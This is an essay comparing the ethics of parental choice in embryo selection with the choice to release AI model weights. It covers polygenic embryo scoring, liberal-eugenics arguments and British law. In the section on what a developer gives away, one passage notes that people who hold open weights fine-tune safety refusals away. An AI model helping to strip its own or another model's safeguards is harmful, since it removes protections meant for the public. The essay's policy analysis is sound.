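# Parental choice in embryo selection as a model for releasing AI model weights

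## Embryo selection, open-weight models and how the comparison works

Embryo selection means using genetic tests to choose which of several embryos to implant. It is part of in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which a laboratory fertilises eggs outside the body. An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The two technologies are technically unrelated, but each has led to a dispute over whether private parties should be free to make an important choice themselves or whether the state should limit it.

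The permissive view in reproductive ethics, called liberal eugenics, is that parents may choose their children's genetic traits by their own values while the state stays neutral. The word "eugenics" is associated with forced sterilisation and Nazi mass murder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Eugenics* (2014), defenders of the liberal version condemn those programmes, which states imposed by force, and defend the free decisions of individual parents. Private parties now also largely decide for themselves whether to release an AI model's weights. The question is whether the reasons for leaving the choice to parents also apply to the developer who releases a model, or to the person who downloads it.

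### How embryo selection works

A couple who use IVF may get as many as ten embryos, according to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. If they want one child, someone has to choose among the embryos. At first, doctors looked at them and picked the one that seemed healthiest. Later they began to test for severe disorders that were easy to detect, such as Down syndrome and cystic fibrosis.

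The physical procedure is much the same whichever test is used. *Molecular mechanisms of TTC21B gene mutations in nephronophthisis type 12*, a paper on an inherited kidney disease, describes the procedure for one group of families. The laboratory grew the embryos to day five, took five to eight cells from the outer layer of each, analysed the DNA in those cells and chose an unaffected embryo for implantation.

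*A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) lists three established kinds of preimplantation genetic testing (PGT). PGT-A finds embryos with the wrong number of chromosomes, PGT-SR finds rearranged chromosomes, and PGT-M finds a single-gene variant that causes a disease such as sickle cell anaemia. When the family's variant is known, PGT-M gives close to a yes-or-no result. Britain's fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), has approved testing for more than 1,900 serious inherited conditions, its chair Julia Chain said in a 2025 speech, *HFEA Chair, Julia Chain, on what genomics mean for fertility treatment*.

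Unlike sickle cell anaemia, most common diseases and traits such as height depend on the environment and on many genetic variants, each with a very small effect. A polygenic score adds up these small effects to predict a trait or disease risk. PGT-P is preimplantation genetic testing that ranks embryos by their polygenic scores. Chain called it a fundamental break with the earlier tests because it estimates the likelihood of a condition rather than searching for its presence.

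The arithmetic is simple. Researchers study large numbers of people and estimate a weight β for each variant. An embryo carries zero, one or two copies of variant *k*; call that number *x*ₖ. The score is then

score = β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + … + βₙ*x*ₙ

According to Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, a single variant might add between 0.1 and 1 millimetre of height per copy. In an invented example, three variants add 0.4, 0.1 and 0.8 millimetres per copy. An embryo with two copies of the first, one of the second and none of the third scores 0.9. A sibling embryo with one, none and two copies scores 2.0, so it ranks higher, with a predicted height advantage of 1.1 millimetres. Real scores use far more variants. Wang and colleagues worked with breast cancer scores that used 111, 263 and 313 variants.

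In the same study, they also calculated what a breast cancer score would have shown in 310 past IVF cycles. The couples had come for single-gene testing and had 1,722 embryos in total. Only 55% of the cycles produced three or more embryos fit for transfer. Within a cycle, the highest and lowest embryos were typically about 25 percentiles apart. If the clinic had picked by score instead of appearance, the chosen embryo's predicted risk would have been about 12 percentiles lower on average. Nobody has shown that a shift of that size prevents any cancer. In the study's cohort of sisters, some with breast cancer and some without, the best of the scores had a discrimination of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

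The number of embryos matters because sibling embryos share about half their genetic material, so their scores tend to be close together. Porneso puts the practical minimum at five embryos. That makes PGT-P a poor fit for many infertile couples, the people doctors developed IVF to help. Several American start-ups sell it anyway. CBS News reported in *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* in December 2026 that one of them, Nucleus Genomics, advertises screening for roughly 2,000 hereditary diseases and predictions of height, eye colour and intelligence.

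Embryo selection can only pick from the genes two parents happened to pass on, whereas gene editing rewrites the embryo's DNA. In 2018, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui edited embryos to disable a pathway that HIV uses to infect cells, and three babies were reportedly born. Most countries prohibit editing for reproduction, but companies are pursuing it, including Origin Genomics, a New York start-up that Stein (2026) profiled in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*. The difference between selection and editing also matters for the comparison with AI models.

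### What a developer gives away with the weights

A model's weights are numerical parameters set during training. Developers run training code on a large body of data, which adjusts billions of these parameters until the model's outputs are good enough. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma compare the model's code to a building's blueprint and the weights to its furniture, which determines how people use the building. Someone with both the code and the weights can run the model, but the code is of little use without the weights.

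The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, sells access to the model and can monitor or withdraw that access. Customers use the model through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Anthropic's Claude works this way. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of arrangements between closed and fully open. Some developers publish weights under a licence with conditions, and a few also publish the training data and code. Most models that people call "open source" are only open-weight. Meta's Llama is one, and its licence requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to negotiate separate terms.

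Four things separate the person with a downloaded copy from the customer of a closed model.

- She can run it with no connection to anyone, so sensitive data never leaves her machine.
- She can keep the same version for as long as she likes, where a hosted model may change without notice.
- She can fine-tune it as she pleases. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model that changes how it behaves. Some closed developers offer it too, but on their own servers and within their own rules.
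- She can pass the result on.

These freedoms include the freedom to remove safeguards. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and a user who holds the weights can train the refusals away. People have fine-tuned thousands of open text models for this purpose, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Not everyone who wants such a version means harm. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who run models at home, found that some users sought unrestricted models because they rejected paternalistic control.

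Anyone can download an open-weight model, but running the largest ones takes expensive hardware. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, priced the graphics processors needed for the largest Llama model of the time at a minimum of $200,000, and at $300,000 for the version with full numerical precision. Smaller models derived from larger ones ran on a personal computer. Individuals can therefore run small models themselves, but the largest are mainly usable by organisations with money or people who rent computing power.

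A developer who hosts a model can watch how people use it, cap the number of requests, investigate abuse, cut off a customer, update the safeguards or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer loses all of these controls over any copy that somebody has downloaded. The developer may not even learn that the copy exists. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe release as one-directional, since a developer can open a closed model later but cannot undo the release. Their description is notable because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, releases open models itself.

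HFEA chief executive Peter Thompson explains in *PGT-P is not lawful in the UK, is not supported by evidence* that Britain forbids PGT-P, while companies in the United States sell it. Open-weight models circulate freely, but American officials are debating limits on some releases. Nobel and colleagues note that the strength of Chinese models has made this debate more urgent.

### Who stands in the parent's place

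A web search found no author who argues directly from embryo selection to the release of model weights. The comparison here therefore combines separate literatures from bioethics and AI governance. The matching of roles that follows is an inference that no author cited above has endorsed.

The comparison is difficult because a developer freely chooses to publish an open-weight model, and then a user freely chooses to download and run it. Either could correspond to the parent, and the other roles in the comparison depend on which one does.

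| Part | Embryo selection | Developer as parent | User as parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The parents | The developer that publishes the weights | The person who downloads and runs the model |
| The choice | Which embryo to implant | Whether to release a model, and which one | Which model to run, and how to adapt it |
| The child, as the thing chosen | The future child | The released model | The model as the user has set it up |
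| The child, as the one who lives with the choice | The same child | People who use the model or build on it | The user, and anyone the user runs it for |
| The bystander | Everyone outside the family | People who never touch the model but feel the effects of its release | People outside the user's circle whom its output reaches |
| The state | May forbid a test | May forbid or delay a release | May forbid possession or certain uses |

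The child takes up two rows because it has two roles in the original argument. It is what the parents select, and it is also the person who has to live with the selection. With models, these roles are separate, because the thing selected is a file of numbers and the ones who live with the choice are people. The debate over open weights does not depend on whether the file has interests of its own.

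Comparing the developer to a parent fits the act of creation well, because the developer makes the model, decides what it is like and releases it into the world. People who build on the model inherit its flaws, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and this loosely resembles a child's inheritance. The comparison fits less well on the question of who chooses. Liberal eugenics appeals to many separate families with different ideas of a good life, whereas the decision to release a model is made by a small number of companies with commercial reasons for doing so.

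If the user is the parent, that problem goes away. There are many users, they want different things, and some object to supervision on grounds that a defender of parental choice would recognise. The developer then takes the place of the clinic or testing company, which supplies the options but does not choose among them. But a person who runs a model alone, for her own purposes, is choosing for herself, while a parent is choosing for someone else. Her claim to be left alone might therefore be stronger than the parent's, but the argument for parental choice does not quite fit her case.

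Fine-tuning causes a further mismatch. Picking a model from a hosting site resembles picking an embryo from a dish, but fine-tuning changes the model, and the closest counterpart to that in reproduction is gene editing. Many liberal eugenicists defend both selection and editing, so their arguments could perhaps extend to fine-tuning. But in this version of the comparison, an argument that covers only selection would cover only the use of unmodified models.

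The two versions of the comparison also concern different laws: limits on release, which apply to a few developers whom a government can identify, and limits on use, which apply to anyone with a suitable computer. A person can consistently accept the first and reject the second, but the two are not independent, since users cannot choose a model that no developer has released.

### How to test the analogy

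To test whether the argument for parental choice also applies to releasing model weights, we can list the six premises it needs (P1 to P6) and check whether each is true of models. The argument carries over if all six hold, but fails in that form if any of them is false. Similarity between the two cases is not enough to show that it carries over. A difference between them, such as the fact that an embryo is alive and a file of weights is not, matters only if a premise depends on it.

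Nobel and colleagues test a related analogy in a similar way. Policymakers often reason about open AI from open source software, where openness mostly means access to the source code, and the developers who write the code control that access. An AI model's behaviour depends largely on its weights, which are produced with data and computing hardware that other companies may control. Access to the code is therefore much less useful for an AI model than for ordinary software, and conclusions that relied on the software premise need a new one. In their view, the mistake of treating a model as simply open or closed has made outright prohibition a serious option, which it never was for open source software as a whole.

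A failed premise would remove one argument for leaving open weights unrestricted, but it would not show that governments ought to restrict them, because there are other arguments against restriction. Open Future's *Code is speech, and speech is free*, for example, defends open release on grounds of free expression, without appealing to parents or reproduction, though it grants that such liberties are not absolute.

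Either the developer or the user can be compared to the parent, so each premise needs testing twice, and the answers can differ. Suppose the case for parental choice relied on the choice being a private matter within one household. That premise is plainly false for a developer who publishes weights to the whole world. It is true for a user who runs a model offline to sort her own medical records, but not when she uses the same model to write messages to ten thousand strangers.

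## The case for leaving the choice to parents

In a footnote to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick complained about how biologists discussed genetic engineering. He thought they treated it as a problem of design, and so worried about which types of person to produce and who would control the process. He proposed a "genetic supermarket" instead, in which prospective parents would place their own orders "within certain moral limits". He thought its great virtue was that nobody would decide centrally what future people should be like. The philosopher Peter Singer quotes the passage at length in *Shopping at the Genetic Supermarket*.

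Later defenders of parental choice give different reasons for this freedom and set different moral limits on it, although most of them recommend much the same policy.

### Where the freedom is supposed to come from

The American legal scholar John Robertson bases the case for parental choice on procreative liberty, which *Assisting Reproduction, Choosing Genes, and the Scope of Reproductive Freedom* (2008) defines as the freedom to decide whether to have children without interference from the state. The law protects that decision because having and raising a child is so important to people. What a couple can learn about a future child's genes may affect whether they want to have the child. A state that forbids them to obtain or act on that information therefore interferes with their decision whether to reproduce, and it needs a compelling reason to do so.

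Nicholas Agar, a philosopher in New Zealand, started his argument from the neutrality of the state. *Eugenesia liberal* (Agar, 2012), the Spanish translation of an article from 1998, describes the old eugenics as an attempt to make all citizens fit a single model, which a neutral state does not have.

Agar's argument depends on rejecting two familiar distinctions. The first is the moral distinction between changing a child's genes and changing her surroundings. Parents may already use tutors and special diets to make a child cleverer or stronger, and since genes and surroundings produce traits together, Agar thinks that both kinds of influence deserve similar scrutiny. The second is between genetic treatment of disease, which many people accept, and genetic improvements on normal health, which they reject. Agar doubts that the idea of disease is solid enough to support this distinction, given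 that people once regarded homosexuality and left-handedness as diseases.

His 2004 book *Liberal Eugenics* turned these thoughts into two rules, which a reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out. Under the "nurture principle", parents may produce a trait through a child's genome if they may produce it through her environment. Under the "nature principle", they may bring about any genetic arrangement that they may leave as it is, so if nobody has to correct a child's blue eyes, parents may choose blue eyes.

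The Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu made a much stronger moral claim in 2001, arguing that parents who select among embryos ought to pick the one with the best chance of the best life. He calls this duty procreative beneficence. It covers traits such as intelligence and memory as well as health, because they also affect how well a life goes. But he holds that the state should not force anyone to comply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his view allows the state to try to persuade parents, as it does smokers in anti-smoking campaigns.

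A 2025 essay, *The principle of genomic liberty*, states the permissive position as a rule for legislators: parents have the right to choose their children's genomes freely. The rule covers selection, editing and more ambitious techniques. Its author admits to knowing next to nothing about law, and mostly tries to define the principle rather than argue for it. The essay is most useful for its detailed list of exceptions.

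### The six premises

The following argument is a reconstruction that cites, for each premise, a writer who supports it. None of these writers sets out the whole argument.

| | Premise | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | The choice is central to the chooser's own life. | Robertson |
| P2 | People reasonably disagree about good lives, so the state should stay neutral. | Agar |
| P3 | Parents care about the child who bears the result. | Agar |
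| P4 | Effects on others are small. | Robertson |
| P5 | Mistakes are contained and can be corrected. | *The principle of genomic liberty* |
| P6 | States have chosen worse than families. | Savulescu |

Under P1 and P2, parents have a presumptive claim to decide. P3, P4 and P5 are replies to the most common reasons for overriding that claim: that the child will suffer, that other people will suffer, and that an error will last. P6 is the claim that the state would make worse decisions than parents.

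For P1, the usual source is Robertson's 1994 book *Children of Choice*. A hostile essay in Humanum Review quotes him as calling control over whether one reproduces "central to personal identity, to dignity". But choosing which child to have is a further step. In *Procreative Liberty in the Era of Genomics*, Robertson (2003) defends using a technique to make that choice only when it would affect the decision to reproduce, and sets aside preferences that would not.

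Under Robertson's test, a couple who would rather stay childless than risk passing on a fatal disease have a strong claim to select embryos, but a couple who will have a child anyway and want to use PGT-P to choose the embryo with the higher height score have a weak one. Robertson mentions that a more robust theory might protect any preference about the child, and *The principle of genomic liberty* does protect such preferences. P1 covers height and intelligence only under that broader theory, which is harder to defend.

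Defenders also disagree about how much P2 claims. Agar does not want the state to rank acceptable ways of life. Savulescu says that some lives will probably go better than others and that parents who knowingly pick the worse prospect do something wrong, but he does not want the law to enforce this. *The principle of genomic liberty* agrees with Savulescu about the moral duty but opposes writing it into law, on the grounds that well-being is hard to define and people have different visions of a good life for their children.

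The essay compares parents' right to choose with free speech. In 1977, two Jewish lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union helped to defend a neo-Nazi group's right to demonstrate, although the group's views were abhorrent. Similarly, someone can believe that deaf parents should not choose a deaf child and still defend their legal right to do so. The essay also presents neutrality as a bargain between people who want to use the technology and those who find it repugnant. Neither side can use the state against the other, so a religious couple who object to discarding embryos can be sure that no law will make them use embryo selection.

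Savulescu's position is less stable than this. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow (2011) argues in *A Not-So-New Eugenics* that if the aim is to increase the welfare of future people, one embryo will nearly always be the best in a given environment. It is then hard to see why the state should let parents choose a worse one. Savulescu can answer that enforcement would restrict reproductive freedom too much, but that answer relies on P1 and does not need P2. In an earlier paper, *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics*, Sparrow (2007) accuses Savulescu of confusing a reason with an obligation. Parents may have some reason to want the best for their child without having a duty to produce the best child possible. Savulescu could adopt this milder claim, which gives the state much less reason to intervene.

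The case for P3 rests on a comparison between parents and the state. Agar observes that parents tend to pay far more attention to their own children's welfare than a state does when it pursues a broad programme for improving the population. American family law contains a similar presumption. In *Troxel v. Granville* (2000), a dispute about grandparents' visiting rights that Robertson cites, four Supreme Court justices wrote that the state normally has no reason to question a fit parent's decisions about raising a child. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the ethicist Ronald Green holds that "parental love almost always prevails" once a child is born, whatever the child's traits.

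But P3 is about motive, and loving parents can still choose badly. Agar himself imagines strongly individualistic parents who make their children competitive, without any gift for friendship or generosity. The children grow up in a world full of people like themselves, where they can hardly satisfy their desires.

P4 deserves more argument than it has received. Robertson's 2003 article quotes John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which the state may restrict a person's liberty only to prevent harm to others. In 2008, Robertson listed the standard worries about genetic selection, including rising inequality, the treatment of children as commodities and changes in family life. He discussed them only briefly and concluded that, even together, they do not justify banning most forms of screening.

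Robertson says more about twins. Roughly a third of American IVF births at the time involved twins, who are more often premature and less healthy, and other people typically bear much of the cost. He finds it unclear whether reproductive freedom includes a right to have twins. He accepts that a private reproductive choice can impose real costs on others, but instead of a ban he prefers professional guidelines and wider insurance cover, which would relieve the pressure to transfer two embryos at once.

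*The principle of genomic liberty* also concedes that selecting for a very tall son may help him, but that if all parents do it, nobody gains and everyone is less healthy. It would let people disapprove and professional bodies impose waiting periods, but would not let the state prohibit the choice. In practice, P4 means that the effects on others are too small or too uncertain to justify a ban, which is a weaker claim than that they are small.

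P4 also does not count discarded embryos among the "others". Robertson states this assumption openly and thinks rational argument cannot settle whether it is true. People who believe that an embryo has the moral standing of a child will reject P4. Italy's 2004 law on assisted reproduction reflected such a view. It forbade clinics to create more than three embryos and required them to transfer all of them, so parents could not choose among them.

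P5 is partly about scale. One family's mistake affects one family, while a national programme can repeat the same mistake in every family it reaches. This is an inference from Nozick's objection to central decisions, which he did not put in these terms. P5 is also partly about learning. *The principle of genomic liberty* recommends waiting for evidence of harm before legislating, and its author expects children to grow up and report on what their parents chose. The practice can then be corrected, though a child who is already born keeps the genome her parents picked.

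Agar's response to the risk of error creates a problem for P2. He argues that the possible benefits enhancement would build up over many generations are comparable to the disasters that opponents imagine. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that Agar cannot add up benefits while declining to say what counts as an improvement. To use the benefits as a reason for taking the risk, he needs some view of which traits are good, and a neutral state is not supposed to hold such a view.

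### What states did when they chose

P6 rests on history. In 1883, the British scientist Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" for his project of improving human beings by managing who had children with whom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how scientists and officials of very different politics took up the idea in the United States, Britain and Scandinavia. Americans held "Fitter Family" contests at county fairs, where families competed for prizes much as livestock did. American institutions also sterilised people they considered unfit to reproduce, including people who were poor, mentally ill or habitually drunk.

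California sterilised more people than any other state. Its targets included prisoners, patients in mental institutions and women whom officials considered bad mothers. German scientists and policymakers visited the United States to learn from its methods, and the Nazi government went on to sterilise people by force, kill disabled people in institutions and finally set up the death camps. In the United States, involuntary eugenic sterilisation did not officially end until the late 1970s.

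Courts offered little protection at first. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation with the words "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." In *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), it struck down a law for sterilising repeat offenders that covered chicken thieves but exempted embezzlers, and it called procreation a basic civil right. Robertson notes that the court has never overruled *Buck*, but he doubts that it would decide the case the same way again.

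Like liberal eugenicists generally, Savulescu finds the old eugenics movement especially objectionable for "the coercive imposition of a state vision for a healthy population", in a passage quoted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Bioethicist Pushes Us Toward Our Eugenic Duty*. Private ventures with eugenic aims look weak by comparison. For example, a Californian sperm bank founded in 1978 to collect donations from Nobel laureates found that most of them did not want to take part.

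The record is damning, but it supports a narrower conclusion than defenders of parental choice sometimes draw. These states decided who could reproduce and enforced the decision on people's bodies. A state that forbids PGT-P does neither, since the couple can still have children and transfer any of their embryos. P6 is therefore a very strong argument against compulsory selection but a much weaker one against banning a test. The comparison with families is also incomplete, because parents have not had polygenic scores long enough to leave a record of their own.

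### A presumption with exceptions

No defender discussed here believes that parents may do whatever they like. Robertson treats procreative liberty as a presumptive right. Resolving a dispute about it means asking first whether the choice falls within the liberty and, if it does, whether an opposing interest is weighty enough to override it. When the state has a good enough reason, it can infringe the liberty without violating anyone's rights.

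Robertson thinks that reproductive liberty does not cover cloning by fertile people or altering a child's genes "on a lark", because these choices have too little to do with the reasons for valuing reproduction. He would also allow rules that ensure informed consent. The same liberty protects people who refuse tests. His 2003 article notes that no American state had legally required parents to test or to avoid the birth of a child with a disability.

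Agar's limits concern the child. In 1998 he proposed a "maximin principle", which Sparrow quotes in full in *Liberalism and Eugenics* (2010). The principle requires a genetic intervention to improve the child's prospects under every life plan she might adopt, and above all under the plan that would otherwise go worst. Sparrow illustrates the danger it guards against with a boy engineered to be seven feet two inches tall, which would be excellent if he wanted to play basketball but a disaster if he wanted to be a jockey.

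Under the 2004 book's looser test, parents may not reduce a child's "real freedom", a phrase that the reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds unclear. Agar thinks that deliberately creating a deaf child reduces it, even if her parents are deaf and she will grow up in a deaf community, but that lowering a child's IQ does not necessarily reduce it. He also forbids parents to engineer away dark skin or homosexuality to spare a child from prejudice, because this would take attention away from the prejudice itself.

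*The principle of genomic liberty* lists six kinds of choice that a state could restrict without breaching the principle:

- Choices that are clearly very unsafe, such as making a man ten feet tall.
- Choices that remove a core part of human nature, such as empathy or memory.
- Choices with extreme negative externalities, meaning costs that fall on people who took no part in the decision.
- Use of a person's DNA without consent, as in cloning a stranger.
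- Genetic alterations chosen by parents with a cognitive disability so severe that they cannot judge what traits to give a child. The author would prefer to let their caretakers decide.
- Choices that would leave the child permanently and severely unable to communicate her state of mind.

The essay sets a very high threshold for harm to others. It would accept a ban on creating a child with one-in-a-billion disagreeableness and a one-in-600 lack of conscientiousness, who would have a high chance of extreme psychopathy. It would protect parents who wanted a child with one-in-40 disagreeableness and a one-in-six lack of conscientiousness, even if the child caused some difficulties for others. It would also protect a blind couple who chose a blind child, although the child might need some public assistance. It directly contradicts Agar on deafness.

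Few of these exceptions are relevant to embryo selection as clinics now practise it. A couple choosing among their own embryos cannot produce a ten-foot man or clone a stranger. The exceptions mainly limit future editing and cloning, so under this principle a law against PGT-P would need another justification.

An exception is also not a ban. In the comments below the essay, the author explained that the exceptions only mark the edge of what the principle tries to secure. One reader saw no coherent middle ground, arguing that the state should prohibit any choice bad enough to lose its protection. The essay contains a good answer, which is that a legislature may not need to forbid an unprotected choice, because hardly anyone would make it or because clinics would refuse to help. The author adds that the list of exceptions is open, and that states should prohibit a use if its result turns out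 to be truly unacceptable.

The argument for parental choice puts the burden of proof on the state, which must show serious harm before it can stop parents from making a choice. Parents do not have to show that the choice is wise. Defenders disagree about how serious the harm must be, and that disagreement can matter more in practice than their shared presumption in favor of parents.

### Sparrow's dilemma

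Sparrow attacks the limits, starting with the case in which parents decide for themselves. They will rely on their own beliefs about which lives are worth living, and they will notice how their society treats people. Where gay people face discrimination or women have worse prospects, even parents without prejudice have a reason to want a straight son. Sparrow fears that the population will end up "overwhelmingly white, blond-haired, blue-eyed, and heterosexual" even though no official asked for it.

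If the state instead restrains parents for the child's sake, officials need a standard for deciding which choices are bad for a child, and any such standard contains a view about good lives. The state will then deny the technology to parents with unorthodox views. Sparrow concludes that, whether parents or officials decide, the result resembles the old eugenics more than the technology's liberal defenders admit.

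Agar's maximin principle was supposed to avoid this. If a genetic change helps the child whatever she comes to value, the state can permit it without ranking anyone's values. Sparrow doubts that any such changes exist. Intelligence consists of several abilities, such as memory and perceptual speed, which may trade off against one another and do not all help with every life plan. Some members of Deaf culture, a community built around signed language, say they would not want to hear. Even perfect health could hinder someone whose ideal is a life of fortitude and sacrifice like Mother Teresa's.

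The Mother Teresa example is not very convincing, since a healthy person has plenty of opportunities for sacrifice. The deafness example is harder to dismiss, because Agar has to judge that hearing gives a child more freedom than full membership of a Deaf community would, and his principle was meant to make such judgements unnecessary.

Sparrow also asks why the principle should apply only to changes that parents make. If a naturally conceived embryo has talents that suit one life plan and handicap others, the outcome for the child is the same as if the parents had chosen those talents. Applied consistently, the principle would require the state to inspect every embryo and even out its abilities. Embryo selection makes the difficulty worse because it alters no genes, so there is no earlier version of the child whose prospects it could improve.

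Sparrow's remaining objections bear on P2 and P3. Agar borrows a test of well-being from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, and one of its criteria is whether a person achieved what mattered. Sparrow points out that this could mean what mattered to that person or what really matters. He thinks parents should rely on their own considered view of what is worthwhile, which means their values enter the choice from the start. He also doubts that parents will protect a child's ability to live in ways the parents despise. He argues that parental love can depend on shared values, and that some parents disown children who reject those values. If he is right, P3 holds most reliably for children who turn out roughly as their parents hoped.

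In his best reply, made in correspondence that Sparrow reports in a note, Agar compares genetic choice to schooling. A liberal state requires parents to give every child a minimum education, and anything more is optional. Under a genetic minimum, the state would likewise stop parents from choosing a child with terrible prospects and otherwise leave the choice to them.

Sparrow answers that setting a minimum abandons the maximin principle, because a child can be above the minimum and still be badly placed to pursue some life plans. He is right, but giving up the principle may be worth it. A minimum does require the state to make some judgements about good and bad lives, but so do laws against child neglect, and few people think those laws put the state in charge of designing children. A minimum excludes only the worst outcomes and leaves a wide range above it, unlike the old eugenicists' target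 for the whole population. The state can therefore restrict some choices without controlling all of them.

The minimum does much less about prejudice. Being light-skinned or heterosexual doesn't bring a child anywhere near the minimum, so the state would have to let parents select for those traits. Agar's separate ban would stop them, but a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews shows that the ban conflicts with his nature principle. Nobody thinks doctors should correct light skin, so under that principle parents should be free to choose it. The review adds that Agar's reason for the ban applies much more widely. If engineering away dark skin distracts a society from its racism, engineering for intelligence may also distract it from improving life for less intelligent people.

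Savulescu and his co-author Guy Kahane accept the consequence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that society should fight injustice by changing how it treats people and leave reproductive choices alone. Surprisingly, Sparrow gives liberals nearly the same advice. He says that if they have to choose, they should let parents do as they like and admit that public opinion and market forces will then shape the population. He expects the short-term consequences to be fairly mild.

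That expectation looks reasonable for polygenic selection, given the modest shift in predicted risk that Wang and colleagues calculated. Sex is different because clinics can identify it with existing tests, and Robertson expected it to be one of the few non-medical traits simple enough for parents to select. In a society that treats girls badly, choosing a boy may serve the child, satisfy the parents and meet any plausible minimum. A defender of parental choice who would still let the state forbid sex selection has to appeal to the interests of people outside the family, and the defender's case then depends heavily on P4.

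## The case for state prohibition, and how the British ban works

In Britain, parents may not select a child's sex, except to avoid a serious illness that mainly affects one sex. Officials do not have to show that a particular couple's choice would hurt anybody, because clinics may test embryos only for purposes that Parliament has listed. The list does not include ranking embryos by polygenic score.

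### A ban with five exceptions

The rule is in a schedule to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, in a paragraph that Parliament added in 2008. Clinics need a licence from the HFEA, and a licence "cannot authorise the testing of an embryo" except for these purposes:

- to find an abnormality that may stop the embryo from resulting in a live birth
- to find a gene, chromosome or mitochondrion abnormality, where there is a "particular risk" that the embryo has one
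- to find the embryo's sex, where there is a particular risk of a serious condition that affects only or mainly one sex
- to find out whether the child's tissue would match that of a seriously ill brother or sister
- to settle whose eggs or sperm produced the embryo, if that is uncertain

Tests for inherited disease must meet two standards. First, there must be a particular risk that the embryo being tested has the abnormality. The government's explanatory notes to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* give a family history of the disease as an example of evidence. Second, the HFEA must be satisfied that anyone with the abnormality runs a "significant risk" of a serious disability or illness. A test for cystic fibrosis easily meets both standards when both parents carry a variant that causes it.

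A couple with no family history who want the embryo with the lowest risk of heart disease do not meet the first requirement. Thompson argues that the conditions PGT-P screens for would not meet the second either. Short stature and average intelligence are not illnesses. A couple already testing for cystic fibrosis cannot add a polygenic score, because the HFEA has to approve each further abnormality by the same standard of seriousness.

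Chain's distinction between estimating the likelihood of a condition and searching for its presence is not clear-cut. Clinics may test embryos for harmful variants in the BRCA genes, which greatly raise the risk of breast cancer but do not make it certain. So the Act allows testing even when it is uncertain whether the child will fall ill, but it requires a specific abnormality that creates the risk. A polygenic score usually doesn't identify one, because it combines many common variants that each have a very small effect.

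The opposite kind of law would permit every embryo test until somebody showed that it caused harm. A company could start selling a new test at once, whereas in Britain it has to wait for Parliament. The choice between the two rules matters most when nobody knows whether a test works, and PGT-P will be in that position for decades. *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025), an opinion from the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, points out that researchers cannot properly check predictions about adult diseases until the children reach the relevant age. A permissive law would therefore tend to keep the test on sale, since a generation of parents could buy it before anyone could prove harm. The British ban also tends to stay in place, because clinics that cannot use scores to choose which embryos to transfer cannot gather the evidence that might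 persuade Parliament to let them.

The British list also sorts tests by purpose, regardless of whether they have been shown to work. A reply to Thompson in BioNews, a British newsletter on fertility and genetics, uses PGT-A, the test for abnormal chromosome numbers, as an example. In 2019 the HFEA's scientific advisers rated PGT-A red, citing a lack of evidence of benefit and some evidence of harm. They later rated it green for reducing miscarriage but still rate it red for increasing most patients' chances of a baby, according to *Emerging technologies in embryo and gamete testing*, a paper written for them (Mincheva, 2026). Most licensed clinics offer PGT-A. PGT-P would remain illegal even if it became very accurate, so Thompson's complaints that it is unlawful and that it is unproven need separate arguments.

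### What the scores can deliver

The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) advises clinics not to offer PGT-P at this time. It released this opinion in December 2025 and printed it in its journal in January 2026. ASRM would limit the test to research overseen by an institutional review board, a committee that approves and monitors studies on people. It considers choosing height or intelligence outside reproductive medicine and declines to discuss it. The advice has no legal force, and American companies have continued to sell the test.

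Much of the dispute about disease concerns the difference between relative and absolute risk. In ASRM's example, selection by parents of European ancestry might lower a child's relative risk of type 1 diabetes by 35%. But only about 0.34% of Americans have the disease, so the child's absolute risk would fall by 0.12 percentage points. More than 800 couples would have to select an embryo to prevent one case.

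The best worked estimates come from Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021), in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*. Their model assumes that genes and environment together make up each person's liability to a disease, and that people whose liability crosses a threshold become ill. Rejecting only embryos in the top 2% of risk and then picking at random from the rest lowered the risk of disease by less than 10% with current scores. Picking the lowest-scoring of five embryos could lower it by about half.

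Schizophrenia affects at most 1% of people. If 1,000 couples each have five embryos and doctors choose one at random for each couple, about ten of the 1,000 children will develop the disease. If doctors instead choose the embryo with the lowest risk score, about five will, because the model gives a relative reduction of 52%. A company can truthfully advertise that this halves the risk, although the chance of avoiding the disease rises only from 99% to 99.5%. Roughly 190 couples have to select embryos this way to prevent one case, though the same test also gives them scores for other diseases.

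The model optimistically assumes that all five embryos would lead to a live birth, whereas many IVF cycles produce no live birth. With two embryos, the relative reduction falls to about 20% in many modelled cases. Lencz and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound partly because scores often predict less well between siblings, and even less well for people without European ancestry.

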